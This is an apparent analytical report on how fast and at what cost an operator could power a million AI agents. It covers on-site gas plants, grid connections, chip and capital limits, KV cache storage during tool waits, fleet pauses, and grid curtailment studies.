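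Developers have turned to reciprocating engines, which work like the engine of a truck or ship and produce 0.5 to 20 megawatts each. Utilities buy few of them, so more are available. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, has over 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Together they can produce at least 2.1 gigawatts, and the computers need 1.4. The other 0.7 gigawatts presumably covers cooling and spare engines, since a site without a grid connection needs its own backup.

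The air permit a gas plant needs depends heavily on its size. Under federal rules, a plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year usually needs a full review, which can add years. At 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, the rate Holbrook and colleagues use as an illustration, a plant reaches that threshold at about 259 megawatts. A 40-megawatt plant would emit 39 tons a year, a 400-megawatt plant 386 and a 2.5-gigawatt plant about 2,400. The threshold is much lower in areas with poor air. It is 25 tons in Dallas and Houston, so even the 40-megawatt plant would exceed it.

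Project Jupiter, an Oracle site for OpenAI in New Mexico, ran into most of these obstacles. In November 2025 the developer applied to build two separate gas plants, each with stated emissions just low enough to avoid the full review. In one application, it proposed a cap of 248.9 tons, and state officials replied that they couldn't enforce a limit so close to the threshold. After 7,155 public comments, the developer withdrew both applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would cut emissions by about 92%. The state's supreme court still halted the permit process in August.

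The project's gas pipeline was due on 15 August, but it had no approved route by then. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 gigawatts in mid-2028, more than two and a half years after the original applications.

Colossus 2 shows how fast the same approach can be. The data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred metres from the Mississippi border, and its power plant is in Mississippi. An affiliate of xAI bought the plant's site in July 2025. Mississippi let the company run "temporary" turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit, and in March 2026 it approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines. Epoch AI put the data centre's power at about 946 megawatts by September, 14 months after the purchase. The speed depended on the state's exemption for temporary turbines, which opponents are now challenging in federal court.

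xAI had already done something similar at the first Colossus. It built that site in 122 days in 2024, when the grid could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts, and installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines to make up the difference.

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which also uses on-site gas, is closer to a normal schedule. Construction began in 2024, and 0.3 gigawatts were running in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. By 10 September, Oracle had received six of the eight buildings, which Epoch AI equates to 0.618 gigawatts.

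### Existing plants, solar, nuclear and orbit

A data centre can also connect directly to an existing power plant. In May 2026, Texas approved such a connection between a 1,099-megawatt gas plant in Freestone County and a 760-megawatt data centre. Because the generating equipment is already in place, the operator waits mainly for the data centre to be built and for the regulator's approval.

However, the plant's old customers lose its output. Texas therefore attached a condition to both of the deals it had approved by May. Within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT, the data centre must cut its use or switch to backup power, and the plant must send its full output back to the grid. Regulators can also refuse a deal, as they did when Amazon tried to take nearly a gigawatt from a nuclear plant beside one of its sites.

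**Solar with batteries.** A 2024 proposal for off-grid solar sites, described in Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025), gives a time to power of around two years, but its figures of one or two years for land and permits and then one or two for construction add up to between two and four. Land is the main limit on size. A site needs about five megawatts of panels for each megawatt of steady power, and a gigawatt of panels covers about 30 square kilometres. A 400-megawatt fleet would therefore need about 60 square kilometres, roughly the area of Manhattan, and a 2.5-gigawatt fleet more than six times as much. Sites would still need gas backup for long cloudy spells. Epoch AI knew of no gigawatt-scale data centre with plans to run mainly on solar.

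New nuclear plants take too long to build to matter before 2030. The latest American reactor, Unit 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took from 2013 to 2024 to build. Some experts think the first small modular reactors, which would be built largely in factories, could start running around 2030. Restarting a closed reactor is quicker and cheaper than building one. Microsoft is reportedly paying to reopen Three Mile Island, which can generate 835 megawatts, at a cost of $1.6 billion. But this may be possible at as few as three other sites.

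Satellites could in principle run chips on sunlight, without needing a grid connection or having neighbours, and Google is exploring the idea. *Terrestrial Energy Supply Constraints*, an anonymous cost model, finds that electricity on the ground would have to cost 31 cents per kilowatt-hour for orbit to compete in 2026, about five times the six cents used in the price method. It also finds that from 2028 no price on the ground would be high enough. That can't be literally true, because a high enough price would always favour orbit. The model also assumes that satellites never get cheaper to make or last longer. Nobody has yet run a fleet of agents in orbit, so there is no time-to-power figure to compare with those on the ground.

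### What the electricity costs

A rough formula makes the routes comparable. If the owner pays 10% of the construction cost each year, about what a 20-year loan at 8% requires, and the plant runs at full power all year, a megawatt-hour costs

$$c = \frac{0.10 \times K}{8{,}760} + f$$

where $K$ is the construction cost per megawatt and $f$ is the cost of fuel per megawatt-hour. The table assumes $25 for fuel in an efficient new plant on the grid and $30 in on-site engines. It leaves out staff, maintenance and transmission.

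| Route | Construction cost per MW | Construction share of a MWh | Total per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| New gas plant on the grid | $3.0 million | $34 | about $60 |
| On-site gas | $5.0 million | $57 | about $90 |
| Solar with batteries | $6.8 million | $78 | about $80, plus backup |
| Three Mile Island restart | $1.9 million | $22 | $22, plus fuel |

The $3 million figure comes from a Carlyle executive in Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*, who says gas plants cost a third as much a decade ago. The $5 million figure, from Holbrook and colleagues, is per megawatt of computers. If every site needed 1.5 megawatts of generators for each megawatt its computers use, as in Shackelford County, the $5 million would equal about $3.3 million per megawatt of generators, close to the Carlyle figure.

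The solar estimate assumes five megawatts of panels at $1 million per megawatt and 16 hours of batteries at $115 per kilowatt-hour, the price Bye gives for December 2024. Installing the batteries would cost extra.

On-site gas thus costs about $30 more per megawatt-hour than power from a new plant on the grid, or $10.5 million a year for a 40-megawatt fleet. Operators readily pay this because the racks cost them about $1,700 for each megawatt-hour they use, at the $15 billion a year per gigawatt quoted earlier for GB200 racks. Leaving the fleet's racks without power for a month would waste about $50 million, nearly five times the extra cost of a year of on-site gas.

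### The United States and China

American electricity supply has been almost flat for four decades, while China's has grown far past it. Epoch AI argues that American supply stayed flat because Americans didn't need more power plants, whereas many people conclude that the United States can no longer build them. If demand had been outgrowing a fixed supply, inflation-adjusted electricity prices should have risen, but they have barely changed in twenty years.

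This is good evidence that there was no shortage before AI, but weak evidence of how fast American companies can build now that demand is growing. Prices have started to rise. PJM, the largest American grid, holds auctions in which electricity suppliers pay for enough generating capacity to cover future peaks. The bill rose from $2.2 billion in 2024 to $14.7 billion in 2025.

Spare generation in the United States is mostly available outside peak hours, so a new data centre can use it only if it cuts its consumption at peak times or brings its own power plant. China adds plants faster, and another gigawatt is a smaller addition to its larger power system. Epoch AI agrees that China builds faster, but expects the bottleneck in the United States to delay data centres by months rather than years.

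The record since then is mixed. Project Jupiter and the Texas pause suggest longer delays for some sites. But the power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less to build (Epoch AI, 2025).

Building power plants quickly also does not guarantee building AI data centres quickly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. It says American projects move faster than those in most other countries, but warns that grid limits, permits and political opposition are eroding the lead. China's sites are short of good chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

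### How long a million agents would wait

A million agents need 40 megawatts at 40 watts each, 400 megawatts at 400 watts, or 2.5 gigawatts at 2.5 kilowatts. The waiting times below are estimates for a US operator who starts today.

| Route | 40 MW | 400 MW | 2.5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space in existing data centres | about 6 months | about 6 months, if other work makes way | unlikely |
| Grid connection | 1–3 years | 3–7 years | 5–10 years |
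| On-site engines, small turbines or fuel cells | 6–12 months | 1–2 years | 2–4 years |
| New large gas turbines | too large | after 2030 | after 2030 |
| Beside an existing plant | 1–2 years | 1–3 years | few plants are big enough |
| Solar with batteries | 2 years | 2–4 years | 4 years or more |
| Small modular reactors | 2030 or later | 2030 or later | well after 2030 |
| New large reactors | too large | over 10 years | over 10 years |

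The six months in the top row is the time needed to buy the chips. Forty megawatts can run about 22,000 GB300 chips, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. Finding the power is easier, since 40 megawatts is less than half the power of one building in Abilene.

The grid row is the least certain. Its middle value is Rabobank's range. The short wait for 40 megawatts assumes that local lines have room, and the long wait for 2.5 gigawatts includes time to build a new transmission line. In Texas, the pause could lengthen all three waits. For on-site gas, the 400-megawatt estimate is in line with Colossus 2 and Abilene, and the 2.5-gigawatt estimate is based on Project Jupiter's schedule, plus some time for further delays.

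An operator who needs 2.5 gigawatts can shorten the wait by spreading the fleet across seven sites of about 360 megawatts, built at the same time. Each site would take roughly as long to power as a 400-megawatt site, although all seven would compete for the same engines, transformers and electricians. SemiAnalysis expects American data-centre construction to be short of 288,000 workers in 2027.

An operator can also start running part of the fleet before a site is complete. Abilene's buildings opened in stages and average about 100 megawatts each, enough for 250,000 agents at 400 watts per agent. An operator with a similar campus could run a quarter of the fleet when the first building opened and all of it by the time the fourth opened.

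## How to tell whether power, chips or money is the limit

A long wait for electricity limits a fleet only if the operator already has the chips and the money. Price is one way to judge whether power is the limit. A company that can pay tens of billions of dollars for chips can also afford expensive power to run them, which is the main argument against treating power as a lasting limit.

### What electricity adds to the cost of an agent

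A data center drawing one gigawatt all year uses about $0.5 billion of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. The site and its chips cost nearly a hundred times as much. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has estimated up to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, puts the figure at up to $47 billion with Vera Rubin racks.

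Loans for Anthropic's new sites support these figures. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) counts $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of buildings, or roughly $45 billion per gigawatt for chips and buildings together. DIGITIMES's *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* gives a much higher estimate of $80 billion to $100 billion, but for future "gigawatt-scale" sites, which may be larger than one gigawatt.

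A purchase price can be compared with a yearly bill by spreading it over the equipment's life. Epoch AI modeled this for a typical one-gigawatt site that a large American cloud company owns and fills with GB200 racks. The yearly cost includes about 24% of the price of the servers and network and 13% of the price of the building, to cover wear and the cost of capital. With running costs, the total is $8.5 billion a year.

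Electricity makes up about $0.6 billion of that. The model uses a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds 14% for cooling and losses, and assumes that the computers draw 71% of their maximum on average. The table shows how much the yearly cost would rise if the price of electricity doubled:

| Estimate for one gigawatt | Yearly cost | Electricity | Rise if electricity doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
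| Epoch AI, chips last 3 years | $13 billion | $0.6 billion | 5% |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | $8.5 billion | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Epoch AI, chips last 7 years | $7 billion | $0.6 billion | 8% |
| Foxconn, power and depreciation only | $9.1 billion | $1.3 billion | 14% |

Foxconn's electricity bill works out to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for a gigawatt running all year, so it is already based on expensive power. The $15 billion a year quoted earlier for GB200 racks is higher than any of these totals, so using it would make electricity's share even smaller.

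An agent that draws 400 watts uses 3.3 cents of electricity an hour at Epoch AI's price. The total cost of running the agent for an hour is 48 cents by the central estimate. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total to 51 cents, and a tenfold increase would raise it to 78 cents.

Even building a private power supply adds little to the cost of a data centre. Generators and turbines account for about 6% of its capital cost and transformers for about 5%, according to a breakdown by the brokerage Bernstein in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

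Paying a high price for power is still better than leaving chips idle. The site in Epoch AI's model costs about $1,200 for each of the 7.1 million megawatt-hours it uses in a year. If the agents' work is worth at least what it costs, the operator would gain by paying up to about $1,200 per megawatt-hour for electricity that normally costs $83. Actual premiums are far smaller. DIGITIMES puts power from one maker's fuel cells at $130 to $150 per megawatt-hour, less than twice the price in Epoch AI's model.

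Some researchers conclude that complaints about a power shortage are mostly about price. On a podcast from the investment firm a16z, Epoch AI researchers described "energy bottlenecks" as companies complaining about having to pay double for power. Ostrovsky (2026) argues more cautiously in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that operators who can pay for chips will probably be able to pay for power too.

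### Why cheap power can still run short

The price argument shows that operators can afford electricity, but they may still be unable to get it when they want it. Most utilities sell power at regulated rates and connect new customers through a queue, so the price stays low even as the wait grows. An operator willing to pay ten times the usual rate often has no way to offer it, and waits behind others who would pay much less.

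Whether power is the limit depends on how much one more megawatt would be worth to the operator, which economists call its shadow price. Suppose a site has racks that need 100 megawatts but a connection that supplies only 90. Another megawatt would put idle racks to work, and by Epoch AI's figures that work is worth at least $8.5 million a year, while the electricity would cost about $0.6 million. If the connection supplied 110 megawatts, another megawatt would be worth nothing, because there would be no racks to use it. The electricity rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether power is the limit.

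Energy can be cheap and still limit AI companies. In the same article, Ostrovsky writes that energy is cheap relative to hardware and that a lack of grid connection points has held these companies back.

An operator can shorten the wait for power by paying for on-site generation, but must still wait for manufacturers to deliver the equipment. The price argument is therefore strongest over several years, when high prices can lead companies to build new factories and power plants, and weakest for an operator whose chips arrive next month.

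### What each limit looks like from outside

An outsider can't see an operator's shadow prices, but each kind of shortage leaves signs. Most of them have more than one possible cause.

| Limit | Signs | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Delivered chips sit unused, and operators pay a premium for sites with a working connection | Unfinished buildings or missing cooling |
| Chips | Memory and packaging plants are sold out, and buildings with power stand empty | Customers ordering more than they need, to be safe |
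| Money | Lenders refuse projects that have customers, sites and chips | Doubts about one borrower |
| Demand | Working chips stand idle at current prices | Prices set too high, or software that can't use the chips |

If operators retire usable chips early, they are probably short of power, whereas high rents for old chips suggest that chips are scarce. By NVIDIA's figures, a megawatt runs about 24 times as many agents on GB300 racks as on H200s, so an operator that had new racks but no spare power for them would switch off working H200s. An operator with spare power but too few chips would keep the H200s running as long as their work earned enough to pay for their electricity.

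Usage limits are less informative, because they would appear whether a company was short of chips, power or finished buildings. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capacity was not keeping up with demand in April 2026 and that its paying customers faced usage limits and outages. That rules out weak demand at Anthropic's prices, but not a shortage of any of the three.

Usage caps can also appear when a provider has enough power and chips. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that a subscriber who uses ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much but pays the same flat fee. The provider would still have to cap its heaviest subscribers or lose money on them.

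### The evidence for power

The best-known evidence comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In late 2025, he said on a podcast that he had chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", TechRadar reported. He said his problem was a lack of "warm shells" (buildings ready for computers to be connected), not the supply of chips.

This is the sign to expect if power is the limit, and Nadella is in a position to know. But he didn't say how many chips were idle, and he described the problem as getting sites built fast enough close to power, which covers construction as well as electricity. Microsoft had also slowed its data-centre construction earlier that year. Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) suggests that a lack of power explains the slowdown. The slowdown could equally explain part of the shortage, since building less would leave Microsoft with fewer buildings ready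 when its chips arrived.

By June 2026, DIGITIMES was calling power the binding constraint, after two trade events in Taipei where energy had dominated discussion of data centres. Its argument is about whether electricity can reach the sites as fast as the computers do. DIGITIMES cites turbine lead times of up to five years and more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for grid connections. The second figure is hard to interpret because it adds together solar farms, batteries and large customers such as data centres, mixing future supply with future demand.

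DIGITIMES also quotes an NVIDIA sustainability report that calls energy "the Limiter". NVIDIA has good information about its customers' sites, but it has an incentive to emphasize power limits, because scarce power gives customers a reason to replace old chips with its more efficient new ones.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, often sides with those who say power is the limit. Its report *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes that electricity is the most acute constraint on American computing and examines what follows, so citing it as evidence for that assumption would be circular.

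Anthropic's building programme is better evidence that sites with power are scarce. Its data-centre partner, Fluidstack, is assembling the 1.43 gigawatts from five projects of 168 to 430 megawatts each, with several developers. Epoch AI explains that this lets the companies build in parallel and use connections and permits the developers already hold. If power were easy to get anywhere, the companies would have less reason to divide the capacity among several projects. The largest project alone could run a million agents at 400 watts each.

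Power is less likely to be the limit in China, where good chips are the scarce input. Fortune (August 2025) reported that Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured Chinese AI sites and found that people there regarded energy as a "solved problem".

### The evidence for chips and memory

An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging step called CoWoS, which joins the two on a single base. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of both the packaging and the memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced processor dies.

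Epoch AI calculated these shares by converting chip sales into the parts each chip needs, allowing for the time between making the parts and shipping the chip (about 16 weeks for processors and 8 for packaging). It infers that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks in making more AI chips that year. The designers can get more processors by outbidding phone makers for factory time, but they already buy nearly all the packaging and memory, so any increase in those has to come from new production lines.

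AI chips are the main use for this kind of memory, so their makers would buy most of it even in a year when it was plentiful, and a 90% share does not by itself prove a shortage. The stronger evidence is that supply has grown very fast without catching up. Packaging capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, according to analysts' figures used by Epoch AI. In an overview of AI chips updated in November 2026, Epoch AI still described demand as outstripping supply.

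In its 2025 article on America's power problem, Epoch AI expected delays of months rather than years, so it also disagrees with those who call power the limit. Much of the dispute disappears once we separate the number of chips that factories make from the number that operators can switch on. Memory and packaging limit the first, and power can limit the second. Both shortages can exist at once in different places, so Microsoft could have had idle chips while other companies were waiting for deliveries. For the world as a whole, power is the tighter limit only if unused chips are piling up, and nobody has published a count of them.

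Chip sales offer some indirect evidence of whether chips are sitting idle. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Buyers with many idle chips would probably slow their orders. This evidence is only suggestive, because companies order chips long before delivery and may prefer an idle chip to losing their place in the queue.

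The same growth rate shows how fast the power supply has to expand. AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, by the estimate of Epoch AI. If computing power grows 2.5 times while each watt does 1.4 times as much, the power that each quarter's new chips need grows by

$$\frac{2.5}{1.4} \approx 1.8$$

times a year. After three years, the new chips would need almost six times as much new power each quarter as they do today. If power companies and on-site plants can't expand that fast, the limit will move from chips to power even if memory stays scarce.

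### Whether money runs out first

At about $1,200 per megawatt-hour, running a million agents for a year would cost $0.4 billion at 40 watts each, $4.2 billion at 400 watts, or $26 billion at 2.5 kilowatts. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so $4.2 billion is about a tenth of what it would spend in a year at that rate. These costs are for a company that owns its site, and one that rents would pay more.

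The Information cites a McKinsey projection that industry-wide data-centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, and puts the investment required at close to $7 trillion. It argues that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and need large amounts of capital to buy them, so their view may not hold for richer operators.

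Anthropic's loans suggest that money was not the limit in 2026. When the company announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors still committed nearly the full $50 billion in debt. Broadcom backs most of the loan for chips and would cover much of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying. But lenders also provided $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the largest protected part.

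This example covers only one company, and its revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, which made later loans easier to justify. The arrangement also depends on suppliers with strong credit. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to extend it to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first loan's amount per gigawatt, the chips alone would cost almost $700 billion, and it isn't clear how much of that Broadcom could back.

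The largest companies also appear to be nearing the limit of what they can pay from their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or spend their savings. Continued growth would depend on what lenders expect AI to earn, and a fall in those expectations could stop new sites that already had chips and power.

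### What else the operator could do with the chips

An AI company with enough working chips to run a million agents may still choose not to, because it also needs the chips to train new models and serve customers. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It used about half its computing that year for research and training and about half for running models.

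A million agents at 400 watts each would have used 21% of OpenAI's total power, or 42% of the half that went to research and training. At 40 watts each they would have used 2% of the total, and at 2.5 kilowatts each they would have needed more power than OpenAI had. The 40-watt and 400-watt figures assume newer chips than many of those OpenAI was using.

The income a company gives up by using its capacity for agents instead of customers can be far larger than the cost of running the agents. At its peak, Anthropic's revenue reportedly reached $50 million per megawatt. At that rate, 400 megawatts would bring in $20 billion a year from customers, compared with $4.2 billion to run the site and $0.3 billion for its electricity. The company loses this income only if customers are waiting to use the capacity, as Anthropic's were in April 2026. It would need to value solving its problem very highly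 to turn them away for a year.

The company could also free up chips without using more power or turning anyone away completely. For example, Scientific American describes how ChatGPT's automatic mode can send easy questions to faster models and how Anthropic began offering a smaller model by default. The company could also delay a training run, although it might then fall behind its competitors.

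An operator willing to pay can also take over chips that other companies are using. SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing is used for work other than frontier AI. Renting a site that is already running avoids the wait for both chips and power. But it adds nothing to the world's supply, so another user gets less, and the price rises if several operators try it at once.

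Renting also has a limit. A million agents at 400 watts each would use only a small part of the tens of gigawatts that Ostrovsky estimates all AI computing used in mid-2026. To run a hundred million, an operator would have to rent most or all of the world's AI computing.

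## What it takes to keep agents running day and night

A chat service is busiest while its users are awake, but its operator must reserve enough chips and power for the busiest hour of the year. Suppose a service needs 100 megawatts at its peak and 60 on average. The operator must reserve 100 megawatts, and on average 40% of that goes unused. A fleet of agents with the same average demand could run on little more than 60 megawatts, because its work doesn't depend on the time of day.

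### Why agents make a steady load

*CacheWise* (2026) found that in recorded sessions of coding agents, finished tool calls triggered most requests to the model, and user input triggered far fewer. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* calls this pattern a closed loop, in which an agent sends its next request only after the work it depends on is complete. The number of open sessions therefore limits the load, whereas a chat service can face a sudden surge of users.

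In a large fleet, the pauses for tools also average out. If each of a million agents is active 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 800,000 are active at any moment, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 400$$

If agents stop and start independently, the operator can reserve power for slightly more than 800,000 active agents instead of a million. That assumption is weak because a fault in a shared tool could stop every agent at once, and they would all restart together when it was repaired.

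Agents that wait for office staff still follow working hours. Operators can run background agents when chat use is low. In the example above, an average of 40 megawatts is free, enough for a million agents at 40 watts each without a larger power connection. But most of those agents would have to stop every weekday afternoon, so this works only if stopping and restarting them wastes little work or computing time.

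### What happens while an agent waits for a tool

An agent's KV cache is not used while a tool runs, but the agent needs it again as soon as the tool finishes. The operator can keep the cache in the chips' own memory, move it to ordinary memory or a flash drive, or discard it and repeat the prefill later.

The chips' memory fills up quickly. In *TripleKV*, Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues (2026) ran agents on one H100 chip with a model of 30 billion weights. A session of 50,000 tokens needed about 5 gigabytes of cache, so only about six sessions fitted. With 20 agents, the caches needed almost four times the available space. The chip worked on only 4 to 9 requests at once however many agents were open, and at worst half the agents were waiting for their caches to return.

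The figures for current racks give a rough estimate of the energy each choice uses. On Kimi K2.6, a 128,000-token cache also takes about 5 gigabytes, nearly five times the average cache of the 40-watt agent. When memory is full, keeping it there therefore displaces about five working agents, which together would draw 200 watts. An agent that recomputed the cache every half minute would draw 440 watts, so each recomputation takes about 3.5 watt-hours. Jaiswal and colleagues measured 1 to 2.5 seconds to reload 5 gigabytes from a drive. The table assumes that the drive and its processor draw 100 watts during that time and that the chips keep the space free.

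| What happens to the cache | 10-second wait | 10-minute wait |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the chips' memory | 0.6 Wh | 33 Wh |
| Moves to a drive and back | 0.2 Wh | 0.2 Wh |
| Discarded and recomputed | 3.5 Wh | 3.5 Wh |

The first row is the energy needed for the work that other agents could have done in that memory, and it falls to almost nothing if the memory isn't full. By these figures, keeping the cache in place uses more energy than recomputing it once the wait exceeds about a minute, and moving it to a drive uses less than either.

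Recomputing can take far more energy on older chips. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that recomputing 128,000 tokens takes 57 seconds of one chip's time for a model with about 70 billion weights. At a kilowatt per chip, that is 16 watt-hours, as much as a 40-watt agent uses in 24 minutes. Doubling the session length roughly triples the energy needed.

Loading a cache can save energy even when recomputing it is faster. *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU* (2026) found that, in a system of eight chips, loading a 16,000-token cache from a remote store took about 0.85 seconds, while recomputing it would take about 0.3. Loading needs no arithmetic from the chips, so they can serve other agents in the meantime, but only if the loading runs in the background. In that system, loads could stall all eight chips. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) found that below roughly 8,000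 tokens, no drive it tested could load a cache faster than the chip could recompute it, so an operator who looks only at speed would recompute short caches and use more energy.

Recomputing can also be cheaper than storing, because every write adds wear to a flash drive. *Gandalf* (2026) added the cost of this wear to the cost of recomputing for Claude Code sessions on Kimi K3. Wear made up 66–86% of the total with three existing cache-management methods.

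Better software avoids some of the waste. *Idleness is Relative* (2026) points out that many systems can't distinguish an agent in a short tool call from one that has finished, so active agents push each other's caches out and must then repeat the prefill. Jaiswal and colleagues instead predicted when each tool would finish and moved the cache from the drive to ordinary memory just beforehand. This cut the share of requests that waited for the drive from 45–76% to under 10%.

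If part of a cache has to be dropped, it also matters which part, because later tokens take more computation to recompute than earlier ones. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system that drops the early part of an agent's history first, but keeps any opening text that several agents share. Jobs finished up to 60% sooner when the system could also use ordinary memory.

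While one agent waits, others can use the chips, although sharing slows each agent down. *EfficientAgent* (2026) measured a median gap of 9 seconds between an agent's turns, 14 times as long as the agent's own tools needed. The agent spent the rest of the gap waiting for other agents. Giving the server four times as much ordinary memory for caches cut the time to finish all the tasks by 39%. If the server's power draw stayed the same, the energy per task fell by about as much.

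A fleet with no user waiting can accept the slower turns, but it still can't keep all of its hardware busy. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, argue that long sessions can exhaust memory capacity while both the arithmetic circuits and the memory bandwidth are underused. An operator who then buys more chips for their memory also pays for arithmetic circuits that the agents hardly use.

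### Pausing a whole fleet

Stopping a fleet for a few hours takes the same kind of choices as waiting for a tool:

1. The operator stops sending new requests and lets the current replies finish. At 30 tokens a second, a typical reply takes 5 to 15 seconds.
2. The system saves the text of each session, along with the files and the state of any running tools.
3. It copies the caches to drives or discards them.
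4. The chips go idle or switch off. Idle chips keep the model's weights loaded but still draw some power.
5. To resume, the system reloads the weights if necessary, restores or recomputes the caches, and sends each agent's next request.

Only the second step is essential. The text of a 128,000-token session takes about half a megabyte, so a million sessions fit in half a terabyte, while their caches would fill about 5 petabytes. Recomputing every cache would use about 3.5 megawatt-hours, about as much as a 40-megawatt fleet uses in five minutes. *MatKV* (2025) proposes a "ten-day rule" for when storing a cache on flash becomes cheaper than recomputing it, which suggests that storage can still be worthwhile even for a pause of several days.

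Tools are harder to stop than models. A long simulation loses its progress unless it can save its state, and a remote service may close the connection. When an operator pauses only some agents, it is better to pause whole sessions, because a main agent may have to wait for its subagents to finish. Subagents appeared in 44% of SemiAnalysis's recorded sessions, so pausing a quarter of all agents at random would also hold up many of the rest.

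The share of agent-hours a fleet loses in a year is

$$\text{loss} = c + \frac{n \times r}{8{,}760}$$

where $c$ is the share of the year it is stopped, $n$ is the number of stops and $r$ is the number of hours lost at each restart. Stopping for 1% of the year means 87.6 hours, or 35 stops of two and a half hours. If each restart costs five minutes, restarts add about 3 hours and the total loss is 1.03%, or about 90.5 million of the fleet's 8.76 billion agent-hours. Even at half an hour per restart, the loss is only 1.2%.

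This holds for work with no deadline. A proof that would otherwise have been finished during a stop would arrive a few hours later, which hardly matters after a year of work.

### How much load the grid could take with brief cuts

Curtailment means cutting a site's power use for some hours at the request of the grid or the supplier. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), estimated how much new load American grids could take if that load could be curtailed briefly. Average demand on these grids is only about 53% of the peak.

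Norris and colleagues took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas, which serve 95% of the country's peak demand. They treated the highest summer and winter peaks in each area as the most it could supply, then added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total exceeded the limit, they cut the new load by the excess. They then solved for the size of new load that would lose a chosen share of its yearly energy, averaged over the nine years.

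| Energy given up | Room for new load | Hours a year with any cut | Hours with a cut of more than a quarter | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 35 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 71 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 142 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 721 | 4.5 hours |

At 400 watts each, 76 gigawatts would power 190 million agents. In nearly 90% of the hours with cuts, at least half of the new load could keep running, so an operator would slow a fleet or pause part of it more often than stop it completely.

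The study leaves out the limits of transmission lines and how quickly power plants can start and change their output. Norris and colleagues say the results can't be read as an accurate estimate of how much load the grid could add. But the study also leaves out the reserve capacity that grids keep above their highest past peaks, so some areas may have more room than it found.

The total also covers all new customers, not just AI, and varies by region. Texas could take about 10 gigawatts at 0.5% curtailment, far less than the 66.4 gigawatts in the top tier of its connection queue.

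The timing of power cuts also varies by region. In the study, 92% of the cuts in California fell in winter, while 92% of those in the area served by the utility Arizona Public Service fell in summer. A fleet split between the two areas would rarely lose power at both sites at once.

### Trials in Phoenix, London and Virginia

In May 2025, software from Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 A100 chips at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix by 25% for three hours on each of two days, when demand on the local utilities peaked. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software chose which jobs to slow. Each job had a label for how much speed it could lose over three to six hours: none, 10%, 25% or 50%. The software lowered the chips' power limits, paused jobs or gave them fewer chips. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, it met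 every power target, and no job slowed more than its label allowed.

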